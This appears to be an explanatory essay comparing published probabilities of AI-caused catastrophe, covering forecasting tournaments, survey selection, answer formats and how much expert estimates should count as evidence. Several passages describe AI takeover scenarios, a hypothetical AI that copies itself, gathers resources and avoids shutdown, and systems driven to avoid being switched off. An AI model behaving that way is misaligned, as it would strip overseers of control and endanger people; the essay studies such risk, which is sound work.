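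The panel last gave its views on catastrophe in June. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how, after METR published another report in November, many people reconsidered when they expect very powerful AI, though some remained skeptical. If the institute repeated the ninth wave now, the experts might well consider rapid progress more likely, even if they had not changed their minds about how dangerous it would be.

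### What individual researchers said in 2026

Hubinger gave the estimate of more than 10% in reply to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Hubinger agreed, but the estimate covered a longer period, "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036. Many people read the two posts together, and their similar wording may explain why Shendruk later gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030.

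*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the post, but its headline gives 10% where Hubinger wrote ">10%", which would fit an estimate of 12% or 40%. The article also says the danger exists "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger did not state. His post reads as a forecast that already accounts for whatever precautions people take.

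Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, which is consistent with his ten-year figure because he worries about later systems that might improve themselves. He wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for solving alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and is "not clearly on track to" have one. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), quoting the BBC, adds that he did not explain how AI would wipe people out. Readers can therefore see which unsolved problem worries him, but can't check how he got from that problem to more than 10%.

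*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, opened his first Hinton Lecture in Toronto on November 9 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and that no person, including the president of the United States, could stop them. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during or soon after such a takeover, and said that even if nobody did, it would end human self-determination. A takeover would be an existential catastrophe if it proved permanent, but it need not involve extinction, so his estimate covers a different outcome from Hubinger's, as well as a shorter period.

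Christiano found it hard to put a number on "high risk". He said that if development continues as fast as possible, takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would slow development, making the actual risk lower. Newspapers gave more attention to another line from the lecture. In *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Gibbs (2026) quotes him as telling the audience that an "AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most of them. That claim has no deadline, because it compares AI with heart disease, cancer and everything else that might kill them over the rest of their lives.

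A week later, Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk of takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more definite than his statement, since anything above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1% if such numbers are compared by ratio. Christiano added that the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. According to Constantin, Christiano changed his view partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

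Christiano's one-year and three-year estimates are compatible. A 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year if the risk is constant, and he said that much of the risk comes after the first year. A first-year risk between 10% and 20% at full speed would fit both statements.

Most other well-known estimates have no deadline. Axios lists 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for a catastrophic outcome, and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton has sometimes given a deadline, but his numbers have varied a good deal. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as giving "a 10% chance these things will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years", which is about 5% per decade at a constant rate. It also quotes him as saying in April 2024 that the existential threat was "more than 50%", apparently with no deadline.

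Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who founded the company AMI Labs, is at the other end. He wrote on X that any figure for p(doom) is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. This can't be converted into a ten-year probability without his estimate for nuclear war and a time frame, though it sounds close to zero.

The best source for a very low estimate with a deadline is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (March 2024). In the spring of 2023, 11 skeptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while a group concerned about AI put it at 20%. Because the next ten years fall within that period, the skeptics' ten-year estimate could be no higher than 0.12% without contradicting their estimate for 2100. However, nine of the skeptics were superforecasters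 and only two were experts in the subject. AI researchers who think the danger is negligible seem less inclined to publish a percentage than those who are alarmed, so a list of published estimates probably makes the field look more worried than it is.

### Timing and danger

Hubinger and Christiano both expect the danger to come mainly from AI more capable than today's. For anyone who shares that view, a ten-year estimate is roughly the product of two others:

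P(catastrophe within ten years) ≈ P(AGI within ten years) × P(catastrophe soon after AGI arrives).

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance within ten years and thinks catastrophe would follow soon afterwards with a probability of 25%. Another gives 20% and 5%. Their results are

0.50 × 0.25 = 12.5%, and 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%.

Much of the disagreement between the two forecasters is about when AGI will arrive. If the more worried one accepted the other's timeline and changed nothing else, the estimate of catastrophe within ten years would drop from 12.5% to 5%. In this example, timing accounts for a factor of 2.5 in the gap between the two estimates, and views of how dangerous AGI would be account for the remaining factor of 5.

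Differences about timing matter less over longer periods. Suppose both forecasters give AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, as the median LEAP expert does. Their estimates for the century are then 20% and 4%, a fivefold gap instead of a 12.5-fold one. People with similar views about the century can therefore give very different estimates for the next ten years.

"Soon after" also needs a definition, because AGI might arrive near the end of the decade. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the ten years, and a catastrophe would take three years to develop, only AGI that arrives in the first seven years can cause one within the decade. The more worried forecaster's estimate then falls to 0.35 × 0.25, or just under 9%. A forecaster who expects AI to improve itself within months of reaching human level would hardly need this correction.

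The two probabilities in the product aren't independent either. LEAP panelists thought rapid progress would be more dangerous because it would leave less time to prepare. If they're right, someone who starts to expect AGI sooner should also raise their estimate of the danger once it arrives, so the overall risk can change by more than the simple calculation would show.

In an interview with Patel, Christiano said that if development does not slow down, the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three and the risk of takeover is significantly more than 10%. If only superintelligence could take over, these estimates imply that the chance of takeover given superintelligence is well above 30%. Most LEAP experts would disagree with both parts of this calculation. Their median estimate was only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and their definition of AGI was less demanding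 than Christiano's superintelligence.

Bensinger and colleagues, who present the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position, are less certain about when superintelligence will arrive than about how dangerous it would be. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. If researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, they write, "the expected outcome is human extinction". For someone who holds this view, the risk of catastrophe within ten years is not much lower than the chance that somebody builds superintelligence in that time. Evidence about the speed of AI progress that changed their estimate of that chance would change their estimate of the risk by almost as much.

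LEAP's ninth wave gives the clearest evidence of how much timing matters, because the same experts answered for both scenarios. Their median probability of catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. Two experts who agree on the danger in each scenario could therefore differ by a factor of twelve just because they expect different rates of progress. But timing can't explain the whole gap between the panel and Hubinger. Even if the median expert were certain of rapid progress, the panel's figures would imply only about a 2% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by the end of 2036. Hubinger gave more than 10% for the death of everyone, so the estimates would still differ at least fourfold because of disagreement about how dangerous such AI is.

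## Why do informed groups give such different figures?

Some informed groups are even further apart than Hubinger and the LEAP panel. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. At a meeting of AI safety leaders in February 2026, the median answer was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The second question covers more outcomes, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 66-fold difference. The groups may also know different things, or have attracted people who already held different opinions. Differences in how organizers asked the question, and in broader beliefs about how quickly the world changes, could explain some of the gap too.

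### Experts against superforecasters

The institute that runs the LEAP panel held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to test whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on various dangers, including about 30 on AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says participants worked through four stages, refining their own forecasts and written reasons in teams.

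The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about that year, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned a higher score the closer they came. The organizers also gave prizes for good written arguments. Reciprocal scoring encourages people to take the question seriously, but it directly measures only how well they know each other's opinions. There is some evidence that people who do well at it also make better short-range forecasts, but it is unknown whether this holds for forecasts a century ahead.

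| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI causes extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Extinction here included a fall in the population below 5,000. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction was 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100, 37 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030. The wider gap at nearer dates suggests that the groups disagreed about the timing of the danger as well as its size.

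Individual participants disagreed much more than these medians show. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* covers all the participants' answers except those of exactly zero. Among these answers, the 5th percentile for AI extinction by 2100 was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. Even among the AI experts, most answers ranged from one in a thousand to near certainty.

After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster then gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, and the median AI expert gave it 6%. The superforecasters and experts who answered this later survey had earlier put extinction caused by AI at 0.225% and 2%, respectively. Hadshar takes this to mean that AGI's arrival more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate. But the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about extinction from any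 cause, and the median superforecaster in the tournament had already put that at 1%. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the superforecasters' low figure came from doubts about AGI's arrival.

The two groups agreed more about what to do. When the organizers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 more researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### Months of debate, few changed minds

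The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few participants, even the most active, changed their minds. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) suggests that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. Participants who commented on the announcement complained of hasty notes, anonymous teammates and feedback that arrived after they had forgotten the question. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

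Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the lack of movement may come from people looking for confirmation of what they already believe instead of weighing each new piece of evidence methodically, especially when nobody will check their forecasts soon enough to embarrass them. They report as evidence that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

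The second finding suggests that the most worried participants were out of touch with everyone else. But the first can also be read another way, because someone who expects ordinary progress for some years and then disaster once AI surpasses people would also make unremarkable forecasts for the near future and extreme ones for later.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gave both sides far more time. It brought together the 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants whose final estimates of 0.12% and 20% appeared in the previous section. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two sides argued on an online forum and in video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists, including one from DeepMind. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project,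 and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The debate hardly changed the skeptics' median estimate, which began at 0.10%, and lowered the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The skeptics had little to do with that drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Poor understanding of the other side's arguments evidently can't explain much of the gap between the groups. However, the organizers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and such people may be harder to persuade than most.

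The participants also searched for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best they found was a report by METR or a similar evaluation group that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents 22.7 percentage points apart, learning whether such a report had appeared would narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

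Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains why in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The skeptics gave such a report a chance of about 1%, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it came. For their current estimate to be consistent with that, they must expect to end up at about 0.09% if it doesn't come:

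0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%.

If no such report appears by 2030, skeptics would have almost no reason to revise their original figures. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured, but the two groups disagree mostly about what happens after 2030.

### Which side has forecast better so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. That September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the forecasts with the results. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue.

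The experts did better on AI, though both groups underestimated its progress. The organizers checked forecasts for three benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

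Climate experts also expected faster progress in their field than the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may simply tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and in AI that expectation turned out to be more accurate than the superforecasters'.

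These results count against the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk to the extent that those estimates depended on expecting slow progress. They are little evidence of how dangerous advanced AI would be once it existed. Across the whole tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so deferring to the more accurate forecasters wouldn't settle the disagreement. A larger test will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

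### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Many AI experts know little about safety research. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tested how familiar 111 of them were with its vocabulary. One term was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew the term at least fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

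Field found that the experts' opinions fell into two groups. Those who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that operators can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The first group knew less about safety research and wanted AGI sooner than the second. Field suggests that the first group's skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

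The correlations are too weak to support such a strong conclusion. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Even some of this small effect may come from the safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, who knew the terms and were far more worried than the rest. Most of them came from the fellowship program that supported the survey.

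Field also ran an experiment that could separate the effect of learning from that of prior worry. Each expert read a randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news story about AI. Concern rose slightly afterward, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance, and very different passages had similar effects. However, the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past this stage of the survey.

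An hour of argument had a clearer effect on a Harvard audience in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience heard a short talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and then a longer conversation in which a Harvard physicist put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered the same questions before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

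Some of the newcomers may have been agreeing with the speaker out of politeness, and nobody has checked whether the change lasted. Still, exposure to the arguments seems able to raise the estimates of people new to them. It explains much less about why the audience was so worried before the talk, because attendees who had read a great deal about AI risk gave much the same estimates then as those who had read little.

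### Who ends up in the sample

Unlike Grace's AI researchers, the Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event built around a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its estimates before the talk were far higher than the researchers', though partly because the audience was asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

The audience's answers to another question allow a better comparison, because other surveys had used the same wording. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the other surveys, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The voters are the closer comparison because most of the audience came from outside academia. Opinion may have shifted since 2023, but much of the gap is probably because people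 who chose to attend were already more likely to agree.

Selection is just as strong among professionals. The February 2026 figure of 25% comes from a survey at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. It is based on 59 attendees who agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. The mean was 34%, and answers varied widely, with a quarter of respondents giving 14% or less and another quarter 50% or more. But people who think the danger is negligible seldom make a career of preventing it, and the organizers were unlikely to invite people who did not work on it. One critic complained that the survey mostly amplified the opinions of a single cluster of people, and that attendees had received memos by some of its most prominent members. The organizers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

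Their timelines were short as well. The median attendee expected an even chance of AGI by 2033, defined as AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. That is over 20 years earlier than the LEAP panel's date, though the definitions differ. Within the group, attendees who expected AGI later tended to give lower estimates of risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation in estimates. Several attendees said they thought disempowerment was more likely than extinction, and one put extinction below 10%. Comparing the summit's 25% with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction therefore exaggerates the disagreement.

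Two surveys from 2021 show how much estimates depend on which safety specialists an organizer reaches. In May, a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. The question covered outcomes besides extinction and set no deadline.

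Five of the 27 people who named their employer were from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their mean answer was 80%, compared with about 28% for the other 22. Around the same time, another team surveyed a wider range of safety and governance researchers, only one of whom gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an employer. The 75 respondents gave existential catastrophe from AI a median probability of 10% and a mean of 23%, even though the question they were asked also covered deliberate misuse of AI.

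The AI experts in the 2022 tournament were not a random sample of their profession either. About 42% of the tournament's experts across all subjects had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and it is unusual for a researcher to sign up for months of debate about human extinction. The gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore partly reflect involvement in effective altruism. But Grace's much larger survey of AI researchers gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, which is close to the tournament AI experts' 3% for extinction alone. This suggests that selection did not inflate the experts' median very much.

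### Percentages and odds

The second team in 2021 also gave its respondents a list of probabilities to choose from. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. The other survey left a blank for the number, and its organizer thought this difference might have contributed to the gap in results.

In an experiment by the tournament's organizers, the answer format had a far larger effect on college graduates. Those who answered in percentages put the risk of extinction by 2100 at a few percent, while the median for those who answered in the "1 in X" format was around 1 in 30 million, nearly a million times lower.

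It isn't clear which change was responsible, because the second group had both a new format and a set of tiny probabilities to compare with. One commenter on the tournament's announcement thought the format would be enough, since people see odds mainly in lotteries and percentages mainly in elections. Another suspected the examples, and proposed showing one group rare events as percentages and another group common events, such as a coin landing tails, as odds. Separating the effects completely would take four groups, one for each combination of format and examples.

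No one has tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller than it was for the public and still change the debate. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger acknowledges that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

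The format gives more reason to doubt the level of all these estimates than to think the groups would otherwise agree. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same questions in the same way, and their medians still differed eightfold. The format could have created that gap only if it affected AI experts much more than superforecasters. That is possible, but it would not explain why 22 people still disagreed so widely after spending weeks discussing a single probability.

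### A slow world or a fast one

Disagreement about AI seems to be partly about danger in general. Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases. The institute emphasizes that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI. This is true in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was about as large for nuclear war. According to a comment on the tournament's announcement, nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, over seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%.

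Rosenberg and colleagues found something similar when they asked why their skeptics and concerned participants could not agree. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly and that people respond to threats. They also thought that killing everyone would be very difficult, since millions live in remote places. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on their continents, and expected humanity to be in the same position once AI became much more capable. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the skeptics wanted evidence of a system behaving dangerously.

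The way superforecasters are chosen may favor people with the first outlook. Most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions about the next two years or less, and over such periods the safest guess is often that little will change. Someone who habitually predicts little change could do very well in forecasting competitions and still be badly wrong about a century in which AGI arrived. The concerned group's argument about a superior species has the opposite weakness, because it yields hardly any short-term predictions that could test it.

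Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. Skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would by then exceed human performance in over 95% of economically important mental work. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

The two groups almost agreed about the next 1,000 years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being in that time. If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly over the period, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. That is about 19 times their estimate for existential catastrophe by then, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The skeptics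 must therefore think the less extreme outcomes much more likely, expect most of the danger after 2100, or both. The two questions differed in both outcomes and deadline, so we can't tell from the answers which difference matters more.

Some of the skeptics objected to the label. One said "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity than to a 25% chance.

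## How much should researchers' estimates change other people's minds?

Most people can't check a researcher's estimate of AI catastrophe, but they can treat it as evidence. When Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, they learn what one well-placed researcher thinks, and that may tell them something about how dangerous AI is. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of new evidence, shows how far the news should move them:

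odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the researcher would make this report if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false.

Suppose a listener thinks that AI is either dangerous, with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years, or harmless. They give "dangerous" a 5% chance, so their credence in a catastrophe is 5% × 30%, or 1.5%. They then hear a researcher put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. They think 60% of such researchers would say this if AI were dangerous, and 20% if it were harmless. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds that AI is dangerous go from 5:95 to 15:95, a probability of 13.6%. Their credence in a catastrophe nearly triples, to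 about 4%, but they have no reason to adopt the researcher's figure.

The effect is much smaller if the researcher would probably have given the same estimate even if AI were harmless. If 90% of AI safety researchers would give a high estimate when AI is dangerous and 80% would when it is harmless, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and the listener's credence rises only from 1.5% to 1.7%. The same estimate from someone who had spent years dismissing the danger should count for much more.

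A researcher's estimate should also count for less with a listener who already knows the reasons behind it. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues that an expert's probability points to the arguments that convinced the expert. Alexander puts "Yoshua Bengio's p(doom) is 20%" in the same category as "Climatologists believe global warming is real". But climatologists have long records of measurements to support them, so their agreement should count as much stronger evidence than an estimate from Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

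### A hundred similar reports

Five independent reports, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and leave the listener 93% sure that AI is dangerous. A hundred would make the listener almost certain. But AI researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so the listener can't keep multiplying by 3. For the second report, they need to ask how much more likely the second researcher is to agree if AI is dangerous than if it isn't, given what the first said.

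Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. They would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so each follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a thousand followers add no evidence. The same is true of a rumor when everyone who repeats it heard it from the same source. *When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, denies that agreement has to be independent to count, and the arithmetic supports this. If a colleague would endorse a correct estimate 90% of the time and a mistaken one 60% of the time, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, even though they heard the estimate before endorsing it.

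Most groups of experts fall somewhere between a guru's followers and strangers working alone. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the same correlation, r. Together they are worth

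n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. If r is 0.3, ten experts are worth 2.7 independent ones. That fits a remark in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that ten similar experts may provide the information of two or three independent sources. A hundred experts are worth 3.26, and no number of additional ones could bring the total above 3.33.

Language models are an extreme case of estimates that aren't independent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the no-deadline question from Grace's survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the AI researchers in the survey, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' close agreement shouldn't be counted as 241 independent estimates, because Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo the training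 data, including published polls. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, which copying alone doesn't explain, though price is only a rough guide to capability.

Even independent reports can be nearly worthless if only one kind of researcher speaks up. Suppose that 20,000 people do AI research, and that 2% of them would warn the public if AI were harmless and 10% if it were dangerous. Journalists could find a hundred worried researchers in either case, since there would be at least 400. Someone who reads only those hundred warnings learns almost nothing about whether AI is dangerous. The share of researchers who are worried would be informative, which is why Grace's survey, despite its problems, is better evidence than a long list of quotations.

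Selection affects arguments too, because the people who spend years refining an argument are mostly those already convinced of its conclusion. Goldman suggests that when one expert can rebut every point and the opponent can't, a novice may take this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. The sign is less reliable when one side has done most of the preparation.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

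The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments should give these estimates no weight. Their concern is legitimacy. They argue that a government owes people a justification when it limits their freedom, for instance by restricting the open release of AI models, and they don't think an unexplained number counts as a justification. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise, or in principle to assigning probabilities to one-off events.

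An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk by pointing to the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the group always takes some judgment, but in car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. The reference classes people have proposed for AI include the extinction of other species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

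A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI forecasters have nothing comparable. Some estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would stay in control. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which takes the danger seriously, acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

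A reader of the essay pointed out another difference. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one. For AI, "doing nothing" is hard to define, because AI exists only through human effort, and companies make their systems more controllable anyway to sell them.

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts, and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in, with few quantitative models. Forecasters can earn trust through a record of accurate forecasts, as some have in geopolitics. But nobody has a record of forecasting anything much like human extinction from AI, and success at predicting elections may not carry over.

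### Two forecasters and a hundred million questions

Even a long track record might not show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. In Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment, forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F and G forecast different sets of events, and in both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each would have to make before F had a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

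Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening, and F forecasts 0.1% while G forecasts 1%. If it doesn't happen, F scores ln 0.999, or −0.001, and G scores ln 0.99, or −0.010, so F scores 0.009 higher. If it does happen, G scores 2.3 higher.

Let ε stand for G's minimum of 0.01. The forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a share ε of the total, and F's average advantage on those events is also proportional to ε. Over all events, F's advantage is therefore roughly ε², or 0.0001. Luck has a much larger effect on the scores, which have a variance of about 0.1. Averaging over N forecasts reduces the standard deviation to √(0.1/N), and for this to be smaller than F's advantage, N has to be in the region of 1/ε⁴:

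1/0.01⁴ = 100,000,000.

The Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is even less sensitive to small probabilities. With it, F's advantage is roughly ε³, and the number of forecasts needed is about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

These figures are orders of magnitude that leave out constant factors. Including them raises the figure for logarithmic scoring to about two billion. But the result depends heavily on the forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would get identical scores on 99% of them, and luck on those questions would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough. Only about 1,000 of these, the ones with true probabilities below 1%, would affect the comparison, so an organizer who could identify such questions in advance would need to ask only those.

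Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". A test with a thousand questions about rare events would be large but possible. But it would only measure skill at forecasting rare events whose outcomes people can check, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about whether such skill carries over to AI would remain.

### Are the estimates inflated?

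Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and this belief gives them some reason to fear that it will change the world for the worse. In the AI safety community, people can show commitment to the cause by stating a high p(doom). The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, so it may attract people who already worry about extinction.

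The scoring rules also give forecasters an incentive to exaggerate tiny risks. Doing so barely worsens their logarithmic score, while giving 0% to something that then happens makes it infinitely bad. Under reciprocal scoring, participants in a future tournament could predict each other's answers by staying close to the published medians from the last one. Their estimates would then agree more without being more accurate.

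In a footnote to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find these less persuasive and set them aside, because they think that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That principle is reasonable for deciding who has to justify a law, but it can't show that forecasters mostly overestimate the risk. Researchers who make their living from AI, for example, may be slow to conclude that it is deadly. Narayanan and Kapoor also advise anyone who uses the estimates to prefer those of superforecasters. That advice looks weaker since the 2025 results, which showed that AI experts had forecast progress in their field better than the superforecasters had.

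### Decisions without numbers

A government that refuses to estimate the probability of a danger still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a precaution would cost $10 billion and would prevent $1 trillion in losses if the danger is real. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability that the danger is real is above 1%. A government that rejects the precaution as too expensive is acting as if the probability were below 1%.

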